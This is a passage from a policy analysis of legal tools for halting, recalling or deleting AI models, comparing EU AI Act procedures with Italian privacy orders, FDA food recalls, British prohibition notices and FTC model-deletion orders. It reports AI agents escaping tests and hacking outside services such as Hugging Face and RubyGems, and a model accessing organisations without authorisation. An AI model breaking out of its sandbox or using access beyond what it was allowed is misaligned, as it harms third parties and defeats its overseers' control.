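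The maximum European fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, however long the refusal lasts. For a company with $5 billion in turnover, it would be $150 million. The American penalties would grow with each day of refusal. At the maximum daily rate, the penalty under Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would pass $150 million on the eighth day, and the penalty under the FRONTIER Act would reach it on the fifteenth.

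The ceiling is even lower for a fast-growing company, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a provider's revenue has risen tenfold since then, the maximum fine is only about one day of its current revenue. Leading AI companies grow fast enough for this to be a real weakness. A daily penalty set as a percentage of recent revenue would avoid this problem and be fairer than Lieu's flat amount.

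Article 101 of the AI Act tells the Commission what to consider when setting "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and a periodic penalty normally grows with each day of disobedience. But the article expressly grants only the power to fine, and sets no daily rate. If a provider paid the first fine and still refused to comply, the Commission could perhaps bring a second case, but that would take time, and the provider would object to being punished twice.

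In the EU, as in the United States, a fine would be only part of the harm to a provider that defied an order. Openly defying the Commission would also worry the provider's European business customers, who have their own legal duties. The provider might still leave the EU market rather than pay or change its model, and leaving would fully satisfy a withdrawal order.

### How a provider can contest an order

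A provider has more protection against a fine than against the order that leads to it. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can then see the documents behind the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see unredacted versions of the whole file if they agree to confidentiality terms.

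The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, that period starts when the conduct ends. Each request for information or access restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company that appeals risks a higher one.

The rules cover contesting a recall in much less detail. A recital of the Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation where the Act's own are not enough. Under that article, an authority must give its exact reasons, tell the company how to appeal and allow at least ten working days for a response. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Under the EU treaties, a court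 challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission measure, so the provider would have to obey while it waited unless it persuaded the court to grant a stay.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding, meaning only that the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. The FRONTIER Act would not require such a finding, so the US Secretary of Commerce could act on the risk alone.

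The legal basis for this emergency power looks weak. The AI Act's provisions on fines authorise the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and a provider could argue that a new power to ban a model is neither. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the things the Commission can punish, so the Commission's fastest order has the least certain penalty. The Commission could instead fine the provider for the original infringement, or repeat its demand under Article 93 and fine the provider for ignoring that.

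The Commission can ask a provider for proof of a recall under Article 91 and fine it for answering falsely, but the rules do not require the provider to file a sworn statement that it has carried out the recall. Officials could also check whether a public chatbot still works from a European address. Copies that run on a large customer's own servers are harder to check, and for those the Commission would depend on the provider's records or on informants. People who work with AI providers can report violations securely through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

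### The first four months

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents before its powers began, Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers in late August. Most went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with it.

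On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The same day, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the incident report the Act required.

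In October the Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

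The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) reported that formal proceedings would open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but would not by themselves restrict either company's models. The Commission could request a recall without opening formal proceedings.

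Four months is a short time, and nobody has yet tested whether a provider would obey a European recall. The AI Office may also struggle to build a case quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office needs more political backing, money and technical expertise.

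Timing is also a problem for any fine over the attack on Hugging Face, the summer's main incident. Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the power to fine began only in August 2026, after the attack. OpenAI could object that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. It could not make that objection to a penalty for refusing an order it received in December, because the refusal would be new conduct. Punishing disobedience therefore has a practical advantage separate from fair warning.

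### Models still inside the laboratory

The largest legal dispute is whether the Act applied to these incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service because it escaped a test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a related point to Soares. The Act is a product law, built around placing things on the market, and it is unclear how it applies to an unsold model that has entered real systems.

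According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The comparison explains why Europe should care about an escape, but does little to show that the Act covers one. A better argument is that the Act's testing exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. But the Act describes such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agents to break into anyone's servers.

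The Commission also says the duty to control systemic risks applies across a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This is convincing for a model the company sells in Europe, because its provider is already subject to the Act and its duties cover development too, but less so for a model the company never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

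Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, offers a way to cover such models. The Act applies to systems a provider puts into service, and it defines that phrase to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". On Pistillo's reading, the Act would cover a model that writes the company's software or handles its legal work. It would exempt testing before the company starts using a model internally, and models the company builds and uses solely for scientific research.

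One objection is that, for general-purpose models, the Act's scope provision mentions only placing them on the market, not putting them into service. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, replies that companies use a model internally by building it into a system, and that under a recital of the Act a model built into a system counts as placed on the market. This reading is reasonable, but it depends heavily on a recital, and recitals in EU law explain the binding articles without adding to them. A company that used its model only in California could also argue that it was not using the model "in the Union". The Commission might then have to rely on another part of the Act, which covers systems whose output is used in Europe.

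Even if the Commission won this argument, a recall would be little use against an internal model, because the model would not be on the market. The Commission would instead have to request measures that reduce the risk, which require an evaluation first. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that one such measure could be to cut a model off from the internet until its provider has fixed the safety problem. He also warns that a provider could respond to a market restriction by saying it had shut the model down and moved to another. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by extending an order to altered versions of the model.

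### Why the EU has fines and no crime

The Commission is an administrative body and cannot prosecute anyone. Under the EU treaties, the Union can pass a directive requiring member states to make certain conduct a crime, but their own prosecutors and courts handle the cases. For policies it has already harmonised, the Union must first conclude that criminal penalties are essential to make them work. It took this route in 2024 for serious environmental offences. The AI Act is instead a regulation, based mainly on the EU's power over its internal market. Like European competition law, it gives the Commission fines linked to turnover as its basic tool.

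Article 88 of the Act would make it harder for a member state to add its own crime of refusing a recall, because the article gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A national prosecutor who charged a company's managers with ignoring a Commission recall would arguably be exercising that power. Member states do set the penalties for the many other AI systems that national authorities supervise.

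Ireland's planned Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in outline in February 2026, covers the national share of enforcement. It would set up an AI Office of Ireland and divide the supervision of AI systems among existing regulators. Any criminal offences that backed those regulators' orders would therefore do little to enforce a Commission recall, even though several large American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

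Italy has gone further than most countries in using criminal law for AI. Its Law 132 of 2025 made it a crime to harm someone by spreading deepfakes without consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. The law also authorised the government, within 12 months of October 2025, to create offences of failing to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems where the failure endangers life, public safety or national security. Such an offence would punish the original failure, as Slabe proposes. Italian prosecutors have to use older law to charge someone with disobedience.

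### Article 170 of the Privacy Code

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, can limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer users without processing what they type, so such a ban works as a halt order within Italy. Ignoring the ban can bring a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 170 of Italy's Privacy Code adds a prison sentence of three months to two years.

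Until December 2021, anyone who had to comply with such an order could go to prison simply for not doing so. Parliament then narrowed the offence when it converted an emergency decree into law. Prosecutors now have to show that the disobedience caused concrete harm to at least one person whose data the company was using, and they can act only if an injured person files a complaint.

These changes make the offence almost useless against a chatbot provider. If a company stored a user's conversations for a few weeks after a ban, the user would struggle to prove concrete harm and would have little reason to go to the police. The Garante knows best whether a company has obeyed, but it cannot file the complaint on the injured person's behalf. Prosecutors can use China's Article 286-1 without a victim's complaint.

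Lying to the Garante carries a heavier sentence than disobeying it. Under Article 168 of the Code, a false statement in the Garante's proceedings can lead to six months to three years in prison, even without proof of harm. A manager who kept a banned service running and admitted it would risk a shorter sentence than one who falsely reported shutting it down. The rule is sensible because it protects compliance records, but it seems odd that lying about disobedience is so much easier to prosecute than disobedience itself.

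### What Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek did

The Garante has issued three well-known orders against chatbots, all of them after the offence was narrowed.

| Service | Order | What the company did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 2 February 2023 | Luka, its American developer, blocked users in Italy | The Garante suspended the ban in June 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in 2025 |
| ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day | The service returned on 28 April 2023; the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 |
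| DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | Its Chinese developers had already told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them | The app had left Italian app stores, but the website remained accessible |

The Replika order concerned an AI companion that had no effective age checks and could expose children to sexual content. The ChatGPT order had a wider basis. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal ground for training on it, and did not check users' ages. In that order, the Garante warned OpenAI of both the GDPR fine and Article 170.

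OpenAI's case is the clearest example of a halt order that led to specific changes. On 11 April 2023 the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the ban, most due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask Italian users to confirm their age. It met enough of the conditions for the service to return after four weeks. Anthropic had no such list in June 2026, which is one reason its talks with the Commerce Department were difficult.

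The block was easy to avoid. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found in a 2023 study that coding output by Italian users of the software development site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that hide a user's location. OpenAI had complied with the order, but such an order would have been much less useful to a regulator worried about a model's dangerous abilities than to one worried about privacy notices.

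None of the three orders is known to have led to a prosecution under Article 170. Luka and OpenAI obeyed theirs, so there was no refusal to punish. Their obedience is hard to attribute to the criminal offence, because both also faced large fines and stood to lose little money by complying. OpenAI later objected that its €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. Few companies would risk a fine of that size to keep so small a market open for another month.

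OpenAI appealed the fine, and according to press reports a court in Rome suspended it and then annulled it in March 2026. OpenAI had made its changes long before then, so the order had achieved much of its purpose even though the fine did not stand. But a company deciding whether to obey the next order might conclude from the ruling that it could resist the Garante and win.

DeepSeek is the only one of the three cases that resembles a refusal, and Italian law had no good remedy for it. Its developers were in China, where Italian police could not reach their managers and a fine would have been difficult to collect. Removing the app made DeepSeek harder to find, but people could still use the website or download the model's weights and run them on their own computers.

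DeepSeek did cooperate with a different Italian authority, the competition regulator, which opened a case in 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its model could invent false information. The regulator closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to improve the warnings. This was a much smaller demand than stopping the service, since DeepSeek could meet it and keep its Italian users.

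## Food recalls and workplace prohibition notices

Food and workplace safety regulators can already order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and a company that refuses can be prosecuted. In the United States, disobeying a food recall order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been a crime since 2011. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes it a crime to carry on with work that a safety inspector has prohibited. The FDA has issued only one recall order under the 2011 power, while British inspectors serve thousands of notices in a normal year.

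### How the FDA orders a recall

Before 2011 the FDA generally had to persuade a food company to recall a dangerous product or ask a court to order it. Congress then let the agency itself order recalls of any food it regulates except infant formula, which has separate rules.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA can order a company to stop distributing a food only if it finds a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated (contaminated, for example) or fails to declare an allergen, and that it will cause serious illness or death in people or animals. The agency must first give the company a chance to stop selling the food and recall it voluntarily. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately and to tell its suppliers and customers to stop too. The FDA can limit the order to particular areas or markets if that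 would not endanger public health.

The company is entitled to an informal hearing within two days of the order. The FDA can order a recall, with a timetable and regular progress reports, only after offering this hearing. If the grounds turn out to be inadequate, the FDA must cancel or change the order. Only the Commissioner, who heads the agency, may order or cancel a recall.

This sequence stops deliveries before requiring a recall, so the step that is easiest to reverse comes first. A company that wins its hearing can quickly resume deliveries, but it cannot easily undo a national recall.

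On the same timetable, the Commerce Department would have had to hear Anthropic's objections by the evening of Sunday 14 June, two days after Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's staff met officials on the Monday anyway, so a hearing would have saved little time. But it would have required the officials to consider why the models should stay offline, and to lift the order if they had no adequate answer. The food hearing still gives limited protection, because the agency that issued the order also decides whether to keep it.

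### The penalties for refusing

One line of the U.S. Code defines the criminal offence as "refusal or failure to follow an order" under the recall section. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone fell ill or that the company acted willfully. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or three years for a repeat offender or someone who intended to defraud or mislead. The corresponding fines are only $1,000 and $10,000, although a general federal sentencing law allows larger ones.

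The civil penalty for defying a recall order is up to $50,000 for an individual and $250,000 for a company, capped at $500,000 for all violations in one proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. Obeying can cost much more. Raw Farm, the country's largest raw milk farm, said that a recall in April 2026 affected about $1.5 million of its cheese, six times the maximum company penalty for one refusal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Response to a Raw Dairy Toxic E. coli Outbreak* (2026). The FDA can also charge a fee to a company that disobeys.

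The law also makes the FDA choose between remedies. Once the agency has imposed this civil penalty, it can no longer seize the adulterated food, seek an injunction concerning it, or have the company prosecuted for putting it on the market, though the text does not rule out a prosecution for refusing the order. A regulator that fines first could therefore lose its best means of getting the food off the shelves. An AI statute should avoid this, because a provider that has paid a fine may still be running the model.

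### The Park doctrine

The Park doctrine is the rule that a court can convict an executive for a food or drug violation he knew nothing about. It is named after John Park, who ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. The agency wrote to Park about Baltimore in January 1972. Inspectors returned in March and found that conditions had improved but there were still rodents.

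Park argued in his defence that he had given the job to employees he trusted. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975, holding that people who run food companies have a duty to look for violations and correct them.

Park had received a written warning and the problem had continued, but he was not charged with refusing an order. The doctrine would apply even more naturally to a company that ignored a recall order. A chief executive could not escape liability by showing that the order had sat unread in the legal department, because part of the job is making sure that such letters reach someone who can act on them.

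Some officers have received heavier sentences than Park's. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran Quality Egg, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. Each received three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, although neither man had admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

A much longer sentence would be hard to justify on this basis, since even a few months in prison for failing to supervise a food business is controversial. The FRONTIER Act reserves its ten-year maximum for people who act willfully, but a statute could also set a short maximum sentence for managers who negligently fail to respond to an order.

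Food law also makes it easier to identify who is responsible for a recall. FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority FY 2024* explains that whoever is responsible for registering a food facility is also responsible for carrying out any recall the agency orders there. An AI law could similarly make each provider register an officer with the authority to take a model offline, and tell the regulator whenever that officer changed. Managers could not then dispute whose job it was to carry out an order.

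### One order since 2011

The FDA's only mandatory recall order went to Triangle Pharmanaturals in April 2018. The company sold capsules of powdered kratom, a plant that some people take for pain or for its opioid-like effects. Food Safety News' *FDA flexes muscles mandates recall of kratom for salmonella* reports that Oregon health officials had found salmonella in samples they bought at a shop in Tigard, and that four samples the FDA tested were also positive.

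FDA first sent Triangle a formal letter asking it to recall the products voluntarily, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress*. *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order* (Kaur and Ellison, 2018) reports that the company did not respond. The mandatory recall order covered every food containing powdered kratom that Triangle made or held, including untested products. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall*, then-Commissioner Scott Gottlieb cited an "imminent health risk" and the company's refusal to act "despite our repeated requests".

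The same day, the FDA warned the public to throw the products away. The case shows that the agency could complete the legal steps quickly, but its report to Congress does not record how much kratom Triangle recovered, so it is unclear how much good the recall did.

The threat of an order has worked at least twice. The FDA began the formal process against two other companies before 2018, and both then agreed to recall their products, according to The Packer's *FDA issues final guidance on mandatory recall authority*. One was Kasel, a maker of pet treats, which agreed to a recall after a letter gave it two business days to reply, according to Food Safety Magazine. Three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they are better evidence of deterrence than the Chinese judgments because they include companies that obeyed.

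The FDA has hardly used the process since. Its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report to Congress* lists no mandatory recall activity, nor do its reports for fiscal 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. These reports must count both recall orders and the formal letters that offer a voluntary recall, so the FDA apparently did not even start the process in those five years. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still counted one order. The FDA has also rarely used its power to recall medical devices, doing so four times since 1990, according to 24x7's *GAO report finds FDA struggles meet medical device recall termination goals*.

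Most companies recall food without an order. Food Safety Magazine counted 523 food recalls overseen by the FDA in 2025, up from 431 the year before. Companies have their own reasons to cooperate, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping supermarkets as customers. The criminal offence may matter to a few reluctant companies, but it cannot explain most of these recalls.

### When companies still refuse

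When several companies refused FDA requests in 2026, the agency issued public warnings instead of orders. Imperial Nougat refused to recall cookies and candies whose labels did not list milk, wheat and tree nuts (Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning after cookie company refuses to recall products* (2026)). In October, D&M Smoked Fish declined to recall sprats made without the required controls against botulism, and the FDA told shops and restaurants not to sell them (Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk* (2026)). Days later, the FDA warned about a cat food from Darwin's Natural Pet Products that had tested positive for salmonella, after a customer reported that two cats had become ill (Food Safety News' *FDA issues another warning against Darwin's pet food* (2026)).

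A warning has an advantage over an order because it does not depend on the company that refused. A shop can break the law itself by continuing to sell contaminated food, so it has a reason to remove the food even if the producer objects. Cloud companies that offer another developer's model are in a similar position, and a regulator could ask them to stop serving the model while its provider was still disputing the order.

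The Raw Farm case shows what can go wrong when a regulator has the power to order a recall and does not use it. On 15 March 2026 health officials announced an investigation into *E. coli* infections linked to the farm's milk and cheese. Nine people had fallen ill, mostly children under five, and three went to hospital. The FDA recommended a recall, but Raw Farm refused for several weeks.

The evidence linking Raw Farm to the outbreak was strong but did not include a contaminated product from a shop. Henderson (2026) reports in *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends* that seven of the eight interviewed patients had consumed Raw Farm products, and the eighth had drunk raw milk of a brand they could not remember. The FDA tested 19 cheese samples and found the bacteria in one, but that strain matched a different outbreak and the cheese had never gone on sale. The farm's founder said its own laboratory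 had 14,000 negative results. Raw Farm recalled its cheese "under protest" on 2 April. A few days later it withdrew those words but still disputed that it had caused the outbreak (Raw Farm, 2026).

If the FDA had sent a formal letter on the day it announced the investigation, and allowed the same two business days it gave Kasel, it could have ordered a recall by about 20 March, nearly two weeks earlier. An earlier recall might not have prevented any of the nine illnesses, since the last began on 20 February, but nobody knew in March that the outbreak was over.

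The FDA never explained why it had not issued an order. Members of Congress asked whether the farm had benefited from its relationship with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had publicly supported its products. Steven Mandernach, who heads an association of food safety officials, told them the decision was "unusual". He thought the agency had used the power "perhaps only twice", which may include a case that ended before the FDA issued an order.

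Slow recall requests are also an older problem. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that the FDA had no procedures to make sure companies started voluntary recalls promptly, and that in some cases consumers had remained at risk for several weeks. It suggested fixed deadlines for the FDA to request a recall and for companies to act. Deadlines would also make favouritism easier to spot, because officials would have to explain why they had let one pass.

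### Prohibition notices in Britain

A British prohibition notice is faster than a food recall order and needs no senior official. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector can serve one if they believe an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector does not have to find a breach of the law, wait for an accident or consult a judge. The notice must describe what creates the risk, and it can take effect immediately, prohibiting the activity until someone fixes the problem.

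Suppose an inspector finds roofers working ten metres up with nothing to stop a fall. A prohibition notice might forbid work on the roof until the contractor has put up scaffolding with guard rails. Everyone on the site can understand what has to stop and what would allow it to start again, and the inspector can check both by looking at the roof.

For less urgent problems, the inspector can issue an improvement notice, which requires an employer to correct a breach of the law by a certain date. An employer can appeal against either kind of notice to an employment tribunal, normally within 21 days. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal agrees to suspend it. An employer who thinks the inspector was wrong to issue a prohibition notice therefore still has to stop work first.

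Contravening either notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone was hurt. They can also charge a director or manager if the company committed the offence with that person's consent or connivance, or through their neglect. This test is harder for prosecutors to meet than the Park doctrine, because they have to prove the neglect instead of leaving the manager to show that he was powerless.

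The Health and Safety Executive (the national regulator) and local councils enforce the Act. Employers appeal against only a small share of the notices, probably because most concern ordinary hazards, such as an unguarded roof, and few employers would expect to persuade a tribunal that these were safe.

### Evidence that appears after the notice

In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018), the UK Supreme Court had to decide what happens to a prohibition notice when later evidence shows that the inspector was mistaken. Inspectors visiting a Chevron oil installation in April 2013 thought corrosion had weakened the stairways and gratings leading to its helicopter deck. They served a prohibition notice because someone might fall through. Chevron appealed, and had the metal removed and tested. The tests showed it was strong enough to meet the British standard.

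The inspector argued that the tribunal should consider only what was known, or should have been known, on the day of the notice, as the Court of Appeal in England had held in an earlier case. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view. A tribunal must decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice, and it can use any relevant evidence, including tests done later. The judges thought this posed little danger to safety because the notice normally stays in force during the appeal. Cancelling a notice does not necessarily mean the inspector acted unreasonably.

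The ruling lets inspectors act quickly on what they can see and lets companies show afterwards that the danger did not exist. It doesn't help a company that has only repaired the fault, because a repair doesn't show how dangerous the fault was before. Chevron still lost the use of its stairs while the notice was in force.

The same rule would suit AI halt orders. The evidence would be better in one respect, because a provider can keep an exact copy of the weights and experts could test the halted model months later. They would also need the safeguards and settings in use that day, because a model that is safe behind one filter may be dangerous behind another. An order should therefore require the provider to preserve the weights, safeguards and settings. A later section covers whether a company could be punished for ignoring an order that a tribunal later cancelled.

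### Obeying a recall without getting the goods back

A company can do everything a recall order requires and still recover few of the goods, because stopping deliveries, calling every wholesaler, publishing a warning and filing reports on time do not remove the product from people's kitchens. The amount returned depends on whether the company knows who bought the product and whether those buyers think returning it is worth the trouble.

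Compliance with a recall is easiest to check in shops. FDA (2025) told the industry in a letter that officials made more than 4,000 visits to shops after a recall of infant formula linked to botulism, and found the formula still on sale at over 175 locations in 36 states. That is roughly 4 percent if each visit was to a different shop. One shop was still selling the formula more than three weeks after the recall began, and another had put it on special offer. Some had reshelved tins that customers had returned.

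The FDA's figure doesn't cover tins that parents already had at home. American regulators estimate the success of consumer product recalls by the correction rate, which is the number of items companies report having repaired, replaced or refunded, divided by the number they recalled. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the rate for goods already in consumers' hands at about 6 percent in 2017. The share of people protected must be higher, because the rate leaves out everyone who heard the warning and threw the product away.

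Recalls work much better for cars because carmakers can trace most owners through registration records, the repair is free, and a car is too valuable to throw away. According to manufacturers' reports to the regulator, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the vehicles in a typical US recall are repaired within about 18 months. That still leaves millions of defective cars on the road.

A refusal offence should therefore punish a company for failing to take steps such as sending the notices or stopping deliveries, not for a low recovery rate. The regulator still needs to measure recovery. Food companies with registered facilities must have a written recall plan that includes checks on whether the recall worked, but the FDA only encourages shops to have one. The infant formula case suggests that shops need a plan most.

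### Applying this to AI models

A provider can recall a hosted model by closing access to it, so complying with a recall order recovers almost all of the product. Food is much harder to recover once it has been distributed. This makes the first stage of the food procedure, the order to stop distribution, the most useful part to copy. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, however, the provider can comply with the order and still fail to recover those copies.

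A hearing within two days would also work well in an AI law. The wait would be short enough for an emergency, and officials would have to state their evidence while the provider's engineers could still correct a misunderstanding. The voluntary stage is harder to copy, because two business days is a long time if a model is attacking other companies' computers. An AI law could let the regulator skip that stage when harm is already happening and require it otherwise.

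Britain's system of workplace inspectors would be harder to reproduce for AI. An inspector can judge a roof in minutes because thousands of people have fallen off roofs, and builders and tribunals broadly agree on what makes one safe. Food inspectors have laboratory tests for salmonella, and they still had a long dispute with Raw Farm. Officials have no comparable test for whether a model's hacking ability is too dangerous to release, and the experts who looked at Amazon's jailbreak disagreed about how serious it was. Giving a single AI inspector the power to halt a model used by millions would be reckless until such tests exist.

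Orders to halt a leading model will also be rare, so neither regulators nor providers will get much practice. The FDA's record suggests that officials become reluctant to use a power they have used only once, and that companies notice. Smaller orders could provide some practice. A regulator that regularly told providers to fix their logs or switch off one faulty tool by a certain date, much as British inspectors do with improvement notices, would learn how long the work takes and which companies are slow to comply. Providers could also rehearse, as food companies do with mock recalls, by taking a model offline for an hour at night, when few people are using it, with the regulator watching.

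## Deleting trained models on order and proving it

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete trained models, usually ones trained on data the companies had no right to use. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The cases show how much proof of deletion a regulator has accepted. However, the companies agreed to the orders in settlements, so the cases are a poor guide to how a provider that wanted to resist would behave.

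### Three deletion orders

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In a letter to the World Privacy Forum, the FTC (2021) said it had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete every model it had built wholly or partly with the face data of Ever's users.

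The 2022 case concerned WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected health data from children as young as eight without their parents' consent. The companies also paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, according to the Justice Department. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. That case extended the deletion remedy to a complaint about how a company used its system. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes a similar expansion among other regulators and private litigants.

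| Company | What it had to destroy | Deadline for models | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Models built with Ever users' face data | 90 days | Sworn statement, then a sworn report after a year |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Models built with children's personal data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Customers' photos and videos, and models derived from them | 45 days | Yearly certification by the chief executive |

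Everalbum also had to create compliance records for ten years and keep each one for five. HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 60 days to identify outside companies that had received its photos and tell them to delete their copies. An AI provider would need to do the same with cloud partners that hold its weights. Long reporting duties only work if the company survives, and Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

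Everalbum paid no fine in the settlement because the law did not let the FTC seek one for a first offence of this kind. Breaking the order, however, carries a maximum penalty of a little over $53,000 per violation at the 2025 rate, and each day of continued failure to comply counts as a separate violation. Keeping a forbidden model for 90 days after the deadline could therefore cost about $4.8 million.

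Failing to delete the models was not a crime in itself, but knowingly making a false sworn statement about the deletion can bring up to five years in prison. Italian law likewise punishes lying to the data protection authority more severely than disobeying it. The WW and Rite Aid orders are court orders, so a company that defied them could also be punished for contempt.

### Did anyone check?

The FTC published the one-year report from Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision. Paravision's chief executive signed the report under penalty of perjury on 5 May 2022. The company described the deletion in one sentence, stating that it had sent the FTC the required confirmations on time. It did not explain how many models it had deleted, where its engineers had looked for copies or how they had erased them. It did attach more than 30 signed receipts from staff who had received the order. The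 report is therefore much better evidence that managers knew about the order than that they carried it out.

The report shows that a chief executive swore the company had complied. His oath is some evidence of compliance, because he could have gone to prison for lying, but Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) goes too far in treating the report as showing that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms.

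The FTC could demand records within ten days, interview employees who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer, but there is no public sign that it used these powers to check the deletion in any of the three cases. The AI Kill Switch Act would be stricter because it would require officials to verify a provider's confirmation.

In a more recent case, the FTC relied even more on the company's word. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, which makes face recognition software. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 without requiring anyone to delete anything. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, that it had deleted the models too.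 It did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether others derived from them survive elsewhere.

The FTC may order fewer deletions in future. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people saw deleting data and algorithms as "more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

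### Why deletion is harder to prove than a halt

After the June order to Anthropic, anyone could send the models a request to confirm that the public service had stopped, but this did not show whether the company's own staff were still using them.

No test can prove that a provider has deleted a model, because anyone who holds a file can copy it before erasing it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) concludes that cryptography cannot enforce deletion laws against a dishonest data holder. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, showed that proof is possible for data encrypted in quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly, but this method does not work for weights stored on ordinary computers, as providers' are.

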